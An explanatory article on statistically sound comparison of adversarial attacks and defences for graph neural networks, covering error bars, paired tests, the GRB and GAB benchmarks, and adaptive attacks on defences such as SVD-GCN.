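Reusing altered graphs that someone else has published saves the time needed to compute a strong poisoning attack. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* provides a collection of such graphs and describes it as a minimum test for new defences. If even one of the graphs removes a defence's advantage, that defence is not robust in the worst case.

Comparing average performance is harder. Suppose a tester takes one poisoned graph, retrains the victim on it ten times and publishes the mean and its standard error. This error covers the victim's initial weights but not the split, the surrogate or the attack's own random draws. If poisoned graphs from the same attack differ in strength by a standard deviation of 3 points, and retraining adds 1 point, then:

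published standard error = 1/√10 ≈ 0.3 points

actual standard error = √(3² + 1²/10) ≈ 3.0 points

The published error is nearly ten times too small. Before trusting a defence paper's error bars, readers should therefore check whether the experimenters computed a new attack for each split or retrained on one stored graph.

### A worked test: PR-BCD against Nettack

In the 2026 benchmark, PR-BCD came first among evasion attacks on a GCN on Cora with one flip, averaging 32.13% with a spread of 3.50 points. Nettack came second, averaging 29.60% with a spread of 5.19 points. Each average comes from five splits with three runs on each. Is the 2.53-point gap larger than chance would explain?

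An entry for another victim model shows that the spread describes 15 single runs rather than five split averages. On Squirrel, against a defended model called RUNG, Ngo and colleagues list Nettack at 0.27 ± 1.03. A rate of 0.27% is two successes in 750 attacks. If both occurred in the same run, that run scored 4% and the other 14 scored zero, which gives the listed standard deviation of 1.03. The standard deviation of five split averages could be at most 0.60.

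If all 15 runs are independent, the standard error of the difference and the t value (the difference divided by its standard error) are:

standard error = √(3.50²/15 + 5.19²/15) ≈ 1.62

t = 2.53 / 1.62 ≈ 1.6

Two equally strong attacks would differ by this much or more about 13% of the time. The difference would be significant at the usual 5% level only if t exceeded about 2.1. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.8 to 5.9 points, so Nettack could be slightly better, or PR-BCD could be better by almost six points.

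The runs are not fully independent, though, because three of them share each split. In the extreme case, the split would determine everything, and the second and third runs would add no information. There would then be only five results per attack:

standard error = √(3.50²/5 + 5.19²/5) ≈ 2.80

t = 2.53 / 2.80 ≈ 0.9

The truth lies between these extremes. If ρ is the share of the variance that comes from the split, or σ_s²/(σ_s² + σ_r²), then:

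effective number of runs = K · R / (1 + (R − 1) · ρ)

This is 15 when ρ is 0 and 5 when ρ is 1. When ρ is 0.3, it is about 9.4 and t is about 1.2. PR-BCD's lead is not significant at the 5% level in this kind of test for any value of ρ.

Pairing the results could sharpen the test. The calculations so far treat the two attacks as if each had its own splits and targets. Ngo and colleagues used the same splits throughout and fixed their random seeds, so both attacks probably faced the same victims and targets too. If a run happens to have easy targets, both rates rise and the difference between them changes little. For two attacks with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation r between their results:

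variance of the difference in one run = s₁² + s₂² − 2 · r · s₁ · s₂

If the correlation r is 0.6, the standard deviation of the difference is 4.17 points instead of 6.26. With 15 independent runs, t then rises to about 2.3, which is significant at the 5% level. Reaching that level requires a correlation at least slightly above 0.5. Readers can't calculate the correlation from the published averages and spreads, so they need the results of each run.

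A tester can also pair the results node by node. PR-BCD succeeded in 241 of its 750 attacks and Nettack in 222. Targets on which both succeeded or both failed don't show which attack is stronger, so the test counts only those on which one succeeded and the other failed. If there were 61 such targets, PR-BCD succeeded on 40 and Nettack on 21, a gap that is unlikely to be chance. If there were 151, the split was 85 to 66, which could easily be chance. This test treats all targets as independent, but the same well-connected papers probably appear among the targets in several splits, so it would exaggerate the evidence somewhat.

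### The best of seven attacks

PR-BCD was chosen for this comparison after the results showed it had the highest rate of the seven attacks, so its lead should meet a stricter standard than if it had been chosen in advance. The table gives its lead over each of the other six in the same setting, with t values under the two extreme assumptions about independence.

| PR-BCD compared with | Lead | t, 15 independent runs | t, 5 independent splits |
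|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 2.53 points | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| PGD | 2.80 points | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| GOttack | 3.60 points | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| FGA | 4.26 points | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| SGA | 5.86 points | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| L¹D-RND | 18.93 points | 13.2 | 7.6 |

Seven attacks form 21 pairs. Testing each pair separately at the 5% level will make about one pair in 20 look different even if all the attacks are equally strong. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of pairs, which raises the required t value to about 3.3 with 15 independent runs and about 4.4 with five. PR-BCD beats SGA and the simple baseline if we assume 15 independent runs, but only the baseline if we assume five. A careful report would say that PR-BCD had the highest average and that the test did not establish an order among the leading attacks.

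Choosing the winner also inflates its score. Suppose all seven attacks had a true rate of 30%. With spreads like those on Cora and 15 independent runs per attack, each average would have a standard error of about 1.07 points. The highest of seven such averages is expected to be 1.35 standard errors above the true rate, so the winner would score about 31.4%. With only five independent runs per attack, it would score about 32.5%. The same attack would score about 30% on new splits, which would look like a failed replication. Picking the winner on one set of splits and measuring its rate on another avoids this bias.

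The same bias affects papers that propose new attacks. Researchers who try seven variants of their attack and report the best one gain a point or two over a rival attack tested in only one version. Poisoning tests that take the strongest of several attempts at each budget have a related problem, because a lucky retraining of the victim model can decide which attempt looks strongest. Retraining the victim with new seeds after choosing the attempt removes the advantage from that luck.

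Unlike in this example, the baseline is not always clearly weaker. In *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2023) studied attacks that change training labels instead of edges and found that leading attacks sometimes did no better than flipping labels at random. If an attack cannot beat random changes, its rank among more elaborate methods means little. Every comparison should therefore include random changes as a baseline, with as many runs as the other methods.

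### How many runs a one-point gap requires

A tester who wants to detect a true gap of δ points can estimate the number of runs in advance. A common goal is an 80% chance of finding the gap with a test at the 5% level. Each attack then needs about:

n = 7.85 · (s₁² + s₂² − 2 · r · s₁ · s₂) / δ²

The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², before rounding. The first number comes from the 5% level and the second from the 80% chance. With the spreads of PR-BCD and Nettack on Cora, the formula gives:

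| True gap | Unpaired (r = 0) | Paired, r = 0.6 | Paired, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 308 runs | 137 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 77 runs | 35 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 13 runs | 6 runs | 3 runs |

These are counts of independent runs, each ideally on its own split. The smallest counts are somewhat too low because the formula uses a normal approximation. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many runs. Without pairing, the benchmark's 15 runs can reliably detect gaps of about five points, but not gaps of one or two.

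On a small graph, 308 runs are practical. Ngo and colleagues took about 20 seconds to compute one-flip attacks on 50 targets in Cora with Nettack, and 159 seconds with PR-BCD. At those speeds, 308 runs would take less than two hours with Nettack and about 14 hours with PR-BCD, not counting the time to train and tune the victim models. On PubMed, 308 runs with PGD would take about 350 hours.

More targets per run can help too. If every target had the same success rate p, the standard deviation from sampling T targets would be:

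√( p · (1 − p) / T )

For p = 30%, the standard deviation is 6.5 points with 50 targets and 3.2 with 200. The published spreads on Cora are smaller than 6.5, probably because the benchmark mixes very easy and very hard targets, whose outcomes vary less. For example, if five groups of ten targets had success rates of 90%, 40%, 20%, 10% and 0%, the standard deviation would be 4.8 points, which is about the size of the published spreads. The limited number of targets could therefore account for much of the variation, in which case adding targets could help as much as adding runs.

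The number of runs needed also depends heavily on the victim. With one flip on PubMed under evasion, Nettack has almost the same average against a GCN (33.73%) as against GIN (33.60%), but the spread is 3.37 points for the GCN and 22.81 for GIN. If a rival attack had the same spread against GIN, detecting a one-point gap without pairing would take more than 8,000 runs per attack. Since no fixed number of seeds suits every victim, a tester can do a few trial runs for each one, estimate the spread and then decide how many more to do.

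Large effects need far fewer runs. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* reports that attacks designed for a particular defence lowered its measured robustness by 40% on average compared with attacks that ignored it. With five splits, the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases.

### When some runs fail completely

The calculations above assume that results cluster around their average, which isn't always true. *GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear example from a neighbouring field. It compares methods of model extraction, in which an attacker queries a GNN and trains a copy on its answers, rather than altering the graph to cause errors. The score is fidelity, the share of test nodes on which the copy and the original agree. Most of the results are averages over three seeds.

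The table shows four of the twelve methods on Computers, a graph of products that customers buy together, at a query budget of 0.10 on the benchmark's scale.

| Method | Mean fidelity | Standard deviation | Rank by mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFEA_I | 73.7% | 18.1 | 1 |
| Realistic | 67.9% | 45.4 | 2 |
| MEA0 | 67.3% | 3.1 | 3 |
| DFEA_II | 28.4% | 20.5 | 10 |

Realistic and MEA0 have nearly the same mean, but their runs must have been very different. Realistic's three runs had a mean fidelity of 67.9% and a sample standard deviation of 45.4. Because fidelity cannot exceed 100%, one run must have been near 16% and the other two at least 88%. Realistic either worked very well or failed, and its mean is not close to any of the three runs. An attacker who can train several copies and recognise a bad one should prefer Realistic, but one who has a single attempt and needs a dependable result may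 prefer MEA0.

The low rank of DFEA_II is just as uncertain. Its standard error is 20.5/√3, or 11.8 points. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors to each side, so it covers zero to 79%, which includes the mean of the top-ranked method. Zhao and colleagues also list the same mean and standard deviation for DFEA_II at ten times the query budget. Independent runs would be very unlikely to reproduce both figures to the first decimal place. Perhaps training failed in a way that extra queries could not change, in which case the score reflects that failure more than the strength of the method.

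Methods with unstable results also tend to rank near the top or bottom, because their averages differ most from the true value. With only three seeds, one failed run can move a method from first place to the middle of the table. Publishing the result for each seed would show this, and with three seeds it requires only two more numbers than publishing the mean alone.

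## The Graph Robustness Benchmark of 2021 and its common rules

Extra seeds and splits make one tester's results more precise, but testers who choose different budgets and victims still can't compare their results. A shared benchmark sets these conditions for everyone. In *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021) introduced one for graph attacks and defences. GRB combines prepared datasets, code, an evaluation procedure and public leaderboards.

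### An attacker who creates new nodes

In GRB's standard scenario, the attacker injects new nodes, chooses their features and links them to nodes already in the graph, but may not flip edges between existing nodes. THUDM, the Tsinghua University group that publishes the code, justifies this on the grounds that breaking into other people's accounts is usually harder than creating fake accounts and connecting them to real users.

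Three more conditions complete the scenario:

- Black-box: neither the attacker nor the defender knows which methods the other uses. The attacker does have the graph and its features, and can compute his attack on a model of his own. Ngo and colleagues would call this a gray-box setting.
- Evasion: the victim trains on trusted data, such as records of authenticated users.
- Inductive: the validation and test nodes are absent during training, so the model has to classify nodes it has never seen.

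The Python Package Index page for THUDM's *GRB* software illustrates this with a platform that classifies scientific papers. The platform trains a GNN on labelled older papers. When new papers arrive, it adds them to the graph and uses the trained model to predict their classes.

Evasion fits this setting because GRB's test nodes take no part in training. Zügner and colleagues' test nodes did, so they considered poisoning the natural case. But a platform that retrains every year would train on last year's fake papers, and GRB's standard scenario doesn't measure the damage that could do.

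### Why injected nodes need three limits

GRB limits how many nodes an attacker can add, how many links each new node can have, and the range of feature values. In THUDM's code example for Cora, the attacker may add 20 nodes with up to 20 links each, and every feature must lie between −0.9 and 0.9.

The GCN formula shows why one limit is not enough. If each target paper has three neighbours, its d is 4, and a link to an injected node raises it to 5. An injected node with k links has d = k + 1, so its features reach each target in the first layer with weight 1/√(5 · (k + 1)). The table shows the most that one injected node can add to a single feature.

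| Links of the injected node | Weight at each target | Largest effect on one target | Sum over all targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.316 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.098 | 0.09 | 1.76 |
| 200 | 0.032 | 0.03 | 5.68 |

Spreading an injected node's links over more targets weakens its effect on each one but increases the total effect, so an attacker limited only in the number of nodes could give each node hundreds of links. The limit on features prevents the attacker from using extreme values. With 20 links and a feature value of 1,000, an injected node would add about 98 to that feature at every target, which would far outweigh the paper's real words.

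Twenty injected nodes with 20 links each add at most 400 links, or about 8% of the edges in Cora. This budget is hard to compare with a number of edge flips, because the attacker also designs the injected nodes' features but cannot remove any of a target's original links.

### Graphs, targets and contestants

GRB covers Cora, CiteSeer and the larger graphs Flickr, Reddit and AMiner. The largest is AMiner, a citation network with about 660,000 papers.

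Zheng and colleagues group the test nodes by degree. Nodes with few links are "easy" to attack, those with more are "medium", and those with the most are "hard". Zügner and colleagues, who introduced Nettack, instead chose half of their targets by classification margin. Because a node's degree, unlike its margin, doesn't depend on the victim model or how it was trained, grouping by degree gives all contestants the same targets. However, two nodes with the same degree can lie at very different distances from the model's decision boundary.

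The attacks include TDGIA, which looks for structurally weak places to attach new nodes, and another injection attack called SPEIT. GRB also has an attack named PGD, which uses projected gradient descent to adjust the features of injected nodes. Its score therefore doesn't measure how well a different attack, the structural PGD of Xu and colleagues, selects edge flips.

The benchmark tests attacks against ordinary GNNs and models with defences. Two of the defences work with many architectures: layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a model's hidden layers, and adversarial training, which exposes the model to attacks while it learns. Zheng and colleagues found that both could make ordinary GNNs considerably more robust.

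### How an attack earns its place

GRB runs each attack against a range of models and records their accuracy on the test nodes. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Zheng and colleagues combine these results into one score using a weighted average that gives the most weight to the models that resist the attack best, so an attack can't rank first just by defeating weak models.

Here is an example with invented accuracies and, for illustration, weights of 60%, 30% and 10%:

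| Accuracy under attack | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Most resistant model (60%) | 72% | 62% |
| Second (30%) | 50% | 60% |
| Third (10%) | 30% | 50% |
| Plain mean | 50.7% | 57.3% |
| Weighted score | 61.2% | 60.2% |

Attack A does more damage on average, but attack B gets the better weighted score because it does more damage to the most resistant model. This score suits a tester who expects operators to use strong defences. Someone interested in attacks on ordinary, undefended GNNs can use the leaderboard columns for those models instead.

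In the paper's leaderboard table for Cora, the column of attack scores repeats the one for Flickr and doesn't match the accuracies beside it. The CiteSeer table has the same fault. Applying the scoring rule to the ten defences listed for Cora gives about 82.9% for TDGIA and 83.2% for SPEIT. This puts TDGIA slightly ahead, whereas the printed table ranks SPEIT above it, but the 0.3-point gap may be due to chance.

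### What a public leaderboard can and cannot fix

A common leaderboard prevents several of the problems in the original attack papers. Researchers can't give a new attack a larger budget than its rivals, choose easier targets for it or leave out the defences that stop it. THUDM also publishes the altered graphs, the trained models and a script that reruns the leaderboard, so others can find mistakes. Researchers can submit new methods through an online form, and the team promises to verify the results within a week.

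One weakness of fixed test conditions is that if everyone uses the same data split, more runs cannot show how the ranking would change on a different split. GRB's larger test sets may reduce the variation between splits, but measuring by how much would require new splits.

Publishing the trained models also makes the black-box rule hard to enforce. A researcher could download them, try many versions of an attack and submit the one that works best, and no one could detect this from the altered graph. Even researchers who follow the rules may gradually tune their methods to the same few graphs and defences. Testing submissions on hidden models and fresh splits would reduce both problems, but outsiders could no longer check every result themselves.

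The score also depends on which defences are included. If someone submits a defence that resists most attacks, it receives a large weight, and two older attacks may swap ranks even though none of their earlier results have changed. Anyone who cites a leaderboard position should therefore give the date and the list of defences.

### The objection from the 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues write that GRB focuses mainly on global evasion attacks. They object that it omits targeted attacks and poisoning, and that it does not distinguish homophilic graphs, where most links join nodes of the same class, from heterophilic ones such as Squirrel.

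The first two omissions follow largely from GRB's scenario. Its stated purpose is to compare attacks and defences under the same realistic conditions and on graphs of very different sizes. A platform worried about a flood of fake accounts has good reason to measure how accurately a model it has already trained classifies many users. GRB measures this, but not how easily an attacker could change the classification of one chosen account, or what happens after the model is retrained.

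The third objection is harder to answer by appealing to the scenario, because an attacker can inject nodes into a heterophilic graph just as easily. A defence that treats links between dissimilar nodes as suspect may work poorly on such a graph, where many genuine links connect dissimilar nodes. The benchmark could have included heterophilic graphs without changing its rules, which would have tested whether a defence's rank depends on homophily.

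GRB's standard scenario offers little evidence on the disputes over Nettack, FGA and similar attacks, because it injects new nodes, while those attacks mostly change links between existing ones. In August 2021, THUDM added seven attacks to the GRB code that modify the existing graph, but a ranking of them would need its own budgets and rules. The 2026 benchmark has no injected nodes, so its results can't replace GRB's.

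### Signs of inactivity

GRB's public records suggest that development has largely stopped. The latest announcement in THUDM's project description is from 8 November 2021. Ecosyste.ms' *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, an index entry last updated in December 2024, dates the last code change to 6 November 2023. The team may still accept submissions, since it could add results to the leaderboard without changing the code.

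Old software can also make results harder to reproduce. GRB's listed requirements include exactly version 1.8.0 of PyTorch, the machine learning library it runs on. The package on the Python Package Index is still version 0.1.0, and its example loads TDGIA from a different place in the code than the GitHub example does. The package therefore seems to be older than the GitHub code, and researchers should state which one they used.

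### How a library differs from a benchmark

DeepRobust, another widely used project, is a software library of attacks and defences for images and graphs. Zheng and colleagues class it as a toolkit rather than a benchmark. Researchers can use it instead of reimplementing published methods, which reduces the risk that two teams test different versions of the same attack. But researchers still choose the data split, the budget, the target nodes and how thoroughly to tune the victim model, so two teams can run the same Nettack code from DeepRobust and report very different misclassification rates.

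GRB's software can also be used as a library. Its TDGIA function accepts any suitable model and list of targets, and the user sets the limits. For example, a user could allow 40 injected nodes on Cora instead of 20, or attack a single paper. Either experiment could be useful, but its result would not be comparable with the leaderboard scores.

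## What changes when the attack is adapted to the victim

In GRB and most other comparisons of graph attacks, the attacker doesn't know which defence the model uses. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* instead tests adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the defended model, including its weights.

### Seven defences out of 49

The researchers collected 49 papers that propose robust GNNs and sorted them by what each one changes: the graph, the training or the architecture. They chose seven defences to cover most of the subcategories, usually taking the most cited one with public code. Because they chose before running any experiments and reported all seven results, they couldn't leave out defences that held up well. They excluded ten papers on robust training, such as training on attacked graphs, partly because a poisoning attack on such a model would take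 a lot of computation.

| Defence | What it does | How the researchers adapted their attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Removes links between nodes with too few features in common | Consider only links that the filter keeps |
| SVD-GCN | Replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified version | Favour links that survive the simplification |
| ProGNN | Learns a corrected graph during training | Use several copies of the model and start from flips that work on a GCN |
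| GRAND | Trains on copies of the data with randomly blanked nodes | Fix the random seed during the search and start from flips that work on ProGNN |
| GNNGuard | Weakens or removes links between dissimilar nodes | Let gradients reach the links that the filter would remove |
| RGCN | Represents each node by a probability distribution | Follow the model's gradients directly |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the average over neighbours with a softened median | Change the distance calculation so that missing links also have gradients |

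They tested each defence under evasion and poisoning, with both targeted and untargeted attacks, on five data splits of Cora-ML and Citeseer. Their Cora-ML has 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges, so it differs from the Cora-ML graph on which Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack. The edge counts of both graphs match those that Ngo and colleagues list for Cora and Citeseer, which suggests that the two studies used the same links.

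For the targeted tests, the researchers drew 20 nodes from each of six degree groups, ranging from one link to 15–25 links, and allowed budgets of up to twice the target's degree. Untargeted attacks could flip up to 15% of the edges, or 760 on Cora-ML. The researchers tuned each defence, and an undefended GCN, to resist their attacks without losing accuracy on the clean graph, so a defence had to beat a well-tuned GCN to show any benefit.

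### Adapting an attack to SVD-GCN

The attacker first finds out how the defence works and tries attacks that need little computation, such as reusing flips that succeeded on a similar model. The attacker then runs a gradient attack on the defended model itself. If part of the defence gives no usable gradient, the attacker replaces or removes that part while searching for flips. The next step is to choose a suitable loss and tune the attack's settings. Finally, the attacker must test the flips on the complete defence, because flips that fool the simplified copy may not fool the complete one.

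Adapting an attack to SVD-GCN takes some thought. Before training, this defence breaks the adjacency matrix into patterns of links and keeps only the r strongest. Its inventors had noticed that ordinary Nettack's flips mostly disturb the weak patterns, so discarding those removes much of the attack. A gradient attack also fails, because small changes to the graph make the gradients of the decomposition very unstable.

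The researchers estimated how much of each change would survive. If v₁ to v_r are the eigenvectors that describe the retained patterns, each scaled to length one, the score of node i and the weight of a flip between i and j are:

p(i) = v₁(i)² + v₂(i)² + … + v_r(i)²

W(i,j) = ( p(i) + p(j) ) / 2

The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to r, so with 50 patterns and 2,485 nodes the average is 0.02. But the eigenvectors usually have a few large entries, so a few nodes, most likely those with many links, score much higher. The attack simplifies the original graph once, then adds each flip multiplied by its weight. This approximation has stable gradients.

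Suppose the target has a score of 0.02. Without the defence, a link to an ordinary paper with the same score would raise the attack loss by 5, and a link to a hub with a score of 0.98 would raise it by 2. The weights are 0.02 and 0.5, so the expected gain is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 for the ordinary paper and 0.5 × 2 = 1 for the hub. The adapted attack therefore chooses the hub, while an attack that ignored the defence would choose the ordinary paper.

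Developing a first version of the attack adapted to SVD-GCN took about three days, compared with half an hour for Jaccard-GCN. In the untargeted tests on Cora-ML, with budgets of 2.5% of the edges for poisoning and 5% for evasion, the adapted attacks reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to 24% in one setting and 9% in the other. Random guessing among the seven classes would be right about 14% of the time.

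The paper that introduced SVD-GCN had also tested an attack that took account of the defence, but it did much less damage. An attack described as "adaptive" therefore isn't necessarily strong.

### One score for all budgets

To compare defences across budgets, the researchers plotted accuracy against budget and measured the area under the curve. For untargeted attacks they count only the area above the accuracy of a plain neural network that ignores edges, because further damage has little practical meaning. If c(b) is the victim's accuracy at budget b, a is the accuracy of the plain network and b₀ is the budget at which c falls to a, then:

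area = ∫ ( c(b) − a ) db, from b = 0 to b₀

They rescale the result so that the plain network scores 0% and perfect accuracy scores 100%. For targeted attacks they use the whole area under the curve, because the attacks succeed on almost every target within the maximum budget.

Here is an example with invented accuracies for one victim under three attacks. The plain network has an accuracy of 60%.

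| Budget | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | Rescaled area | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 84% | 68% | 66% | 64% | 23.3% | 2.33 |
| Attack B | 84% | 78% | 62% | 60% | 26.7% | 1.67 |
| Attack C | 84% | 72% | 64% | 62% | 24.2% | 2.00 |
| Strongest at each budget | 84% | 68% | 62% | 60% | 18.3% | |

Under attack A, the victim's lead over the plain network shrinks from 24 points to 8, then 6, then 4, so the average leads over the three steps are 16, 7 and 5 points. Each step is five percentage points wide, which makes the area under the lead curve 5 · (16 + 7 + 5) = 140. This is 23.3% of the 40 · 15 = 600 that perfect accuracy would give.

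A smaller area means a stronger attack, so attack A comes first by area. Attack B comes first by average rank. The last row is lower than either because it uses A's result at 5% and B's results at 10% and 15%. Attack C comes second on both measures, but removing it would not change the last row.

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* uses curves like the last row. At each budget it takes the strongest result from all attacks, including flips found for smaller budgets, so the measured accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. The area under the curve measures how well the victim withstands an attacker who can try many methods. An attack that always comes second has no effect on this area, while one that usually fails still counts fully against the single defence it breaks. Someone choosing one attack to run therefore needs the separate rows.

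The researchers also recorded which attacks supplied the strongest results:

- For untargeted evasion, it was almost always PGD.
- For untargeted poisoning, it was Metattack or a new attack called Meta-PGD, which combines PGD's flip probabilities with gradients through training. Unlike Metattack, it can revise its early choices.
- For targeted attacks, it was often a brute-force search that tries each possible flip near the target on the victim itself, although several attacks tied on most targets.

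Metattack's ranking depended heavily on how it trained its model. With plain gradient descent, it was among the best poisoning attacks. With Adam, a popular alternative for updating weights, it did worse than flips copied from an evasion attack. A benchmark that ran only the Adam version would have underrated Metattack.

### How much robustness the defences lost

The average loss of 40% under adaptive attacks is a loss in area, not in points of accuracy. Almost half of the seven defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others were about equal to it. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, but a smaller one than their inventors had reported. The results also varied by graph, with GRAND doing well on Citeseer and less well on Cora-ML.

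Adaptation probably doesn't account for the whole 40%. In the targeted tests, the non-adaptive attack was always Nettack, while the adaptive result was the best of several attacks. In the untargeted tests, the researchers chose the non-adaptive attack by its success against a GCN and the adaptive one by its success against the defence. Some of the difference therefore comes from more attempts against the actual victim. But individual attacks also became stronger after adaptation. For example, many defences stopped ordinary Nettack, but it did much better once the researchers had adapted it.

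Accuracy under these attacks is still only an upper limit on the accuracy a defence can guarantee. The researchers think their estimate is closer to the truth for the GCN, because many people have spent years designing attacks on it. If so, better attacks would probably hurt the defences more than the GCN, which strengthens the negative result.

The successful flips differed from defence to defence. Attacks on SVD-GCN added links between nodes that already had many, while attacks on GNNGuard added links between nodes with very similar features and removed more existing links than usual. The researchers therefore doubt that a single set of flips could defeat every defence.

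Node degree mattered less than in many other tests. When the budget equaled the target's degree, targeted attacks succeeded about as often on nodes with five links as on nodes with one. Well-connected nodes may therefore have resisted attacks strongly in the 2026 benchmark partly because its budget was fixed at one to five flips.

### What passing the stored attacks proves

The researchers also applied the flips designed for each model to all the others. In 15 of 16 comparisons under untargeted attack, the flips designed for the victim did the most damage. But some flips, especially those designed for ProGNN, worked well on several models, so the researchers recommend their collection of altered graphs as a minimum test.

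*GPromptShield* (2026) uses this collection to test a defence for graph prompt tuning, which adapts a pretrained GNN to a new task. The paper describes about 2,700 graphs based on Cora-ML and Citeseer, with five data splits and budgets from 0 to 15%.

A defence that fails the test is not robust in the worst case, but a pass only shows that it resists flips designed for older models. The researchers warn that SVD-GCN, if invented today and tested on the collection without the graphs made for it, would pass part of the test, even though an attack designed for it destroys its accuracy. The more a new defence differs from the seven in the study, the weaker a pass is as evidence of its robustness.

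### The adaptive test in the 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues wanted to compare attacks in a practical setting where neither side knows the other's model or strategy, so they excluded attacks tailored to each defence. However, they ran one attack, PR-BCD, both adaptively and with a fixed GCN surrogate, and described the differences as marginal.

The comparison covers two defended victims, ElasticGNN and RobustGCN (called RGCN in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*). The table shows how many more points of misclassification the adaptive version caused under evasion, averaged over one to five flips. A negative number means the version with the fixed surrogate did better.

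| Victim | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticGNN | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| RobustGCN | −5.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | −0.7 |

Most of these differences are small, but the one for RobustGCN on Cora is not. With two flips, the adaptive version reached 49.3% and the version with a fixed surrogate reached 58.0%. The fixed surrogate also did better at the other four budgets, and at all five under poisoning, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

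The main text and one table caption use "NA" for the non-adaptive version. The other caption labels "NA" as adaptive, which would reverse the result, but this is probably a mistake.

An attacker who knows the victim should never do worse than one who doesn't, because he could use the same flips. Taking the better of the two results at each budget would give 58.0% here. The adaptive search must therefore have missed flips that the ordinary one found. RobustGCN adds random noise to its outputs, which may make its gradients less reliable, or the attack may have needed different settings. The benchmark doesn't test either explanation. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* reports that following the gradients directly was enough for a strong attack on this defence.

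The small differences don't show that adaptation is unimportant in general. Neither victim has a hard filter like Jaccard-GCN's, against which an attacker has an obvious advantage if it knows which links will survive. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* used PR-BCD against such a filter in an untargeted test on OGB-ArXiv. The filter helped somewhat against a non-adaptive attack, but the filtered model did slightly worse than an undefended GCN under the adaptive attack. That test used only one random seed, so the small gap to the GCN is uncertain.

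### The worst case and the likely case

The two studies answer different questions. Ngo and colleagues ask which published attack causes the most errors when the attacker doesn't know the victim. This helps an operator who keeps the model secret and expects attackers to use existing tools. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* measures how much accuracy a defence can lose to an attacker who knows how it works. This matters more to the inventor of a defence, because anyone who reads the paper describing it can look for ways around it.

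A defence that does well against non-adaptive attacks can do badly against adaptive ones. GNNGuard was the most effective defence against the benchmark's mostly non-adaptive attacks on homophilic graphs, but adaptive attacks got past its filter by linking similar nodes. An operator might still find GNNGuard useful against ordinary attacks, but its benchmark score does not guarantee robustness.

Both tests are worth keeping. Attackers rarely have full access to the victim in practice, so researchers who favour adaptive attacks acknowledge that transfer attacks are relevant to security. But secrecy can fail, and an attacker may guess that the operator uses a popular defence. He could then train and attack his own copy of it without seeing the operator's model. A benchmark could include this intermediate case by adding defended models to its surrogates.

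The distinction also affects how to read a ranking of attacks. In the 2026 benchmark, Nettack has the best average rank against defended models on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, but it is still a poor choice for certifying a defence, because many defences stop it in its ordinary form. A brute-force search on the victim is an excellent stress test, but an outsider without access to the model cannot run it.

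### Recent tests of new defences

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still differ in what their attackers know. *β-GNN* (2025) proposes a defence that combines several models, and its Nettack tests use altered graphs from earlier work. Those alterations could not exploit weaknesses specific to the new combination, so the tests can show improvement against familiar attacks but cannot estimate the worst case.

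*RGDM* (2026) tests a defence that generates additional graph structure before a GNN trains on the result. In the standard test, Metattack alters the graph before this step. In the adaptive test, the attacker knows about the defence and alters the final graph, so the generation step cannot repair the damage. With a budget of 25%, adding RGDM still made SG-GSR, another defence, more robust on every dataset (p < 0.05).

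This is evidence that a defence can still help somewhat when the attacker knows about it. But the test compares SG-GSR with and without RGDM, so it doesn't show whether either version beats a well-tuned GCN. It also uses a single budget, well above the 15% maximum in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*. *RGDM* limits its claim to the tested attacks at that budget. A stricter test would start at much smaller budgets, use the strongest of several attacks at each, and include both an undefended GCN and a network that ignores edges.

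## The GAB benchmark of 2026: its procedure, target nodes and tuned victims

Many of the figures in the comparisons above come from the benchmark that Ngo and colleagues published in May 2026, with code under the name GAB. It runs six published attacks and the simple L¹D-RND baseline on six graphs, against four undefended GNNs and nine with defences. Unlike most earlier tests, it always includes well-connected nodes among the targets and puts every victim through model selection. Both rules change the scores and sometimes the order of the attacks.

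### The procedure for one setting

Take one attack, one budget Δ and a GCN victim on Cora. The benchmark proceeds as follows:

1. Draw five random splits, each with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing (about 271, 271 and 2,166 nodes).
2. On each split, train the victim on the clean graph with every combination of hyperparameters in a fixed grid, and keep the combination with the best validation result. Do the same for the surrogate.
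3. Train the victim with the chosen combination, stopping once 50 passes over the training data bring no improvement on the validation set.
4. Among the test nodes that this victim classifies correctly, pick 50 targets: the ten with the most links, the ten with the fewest, the ten with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest, and ten at random.
5. For one target, compute at most Δ flips, starting from the clean graph.
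6. Apply the trained victim to the altered graph. An error on the target is an evasion success.
7. Retrain the victim on the altered graph with the same hyperparameters. An error on the target is now a poisoning success.
8. Discard the flips and move on to the next target. After all 50, return to step 3, until the split has had three runs.

Each score is the share of successes in these 750 attacks. The poisoning score can be higher or lower than the evasion score. With one flip, Nettack's average success rate over the four undefended victims is 26.7% under evasion and 32.6% under poisoning on Cora, but 31.0% under evasion and 30.1% under poisoning on PubMed.

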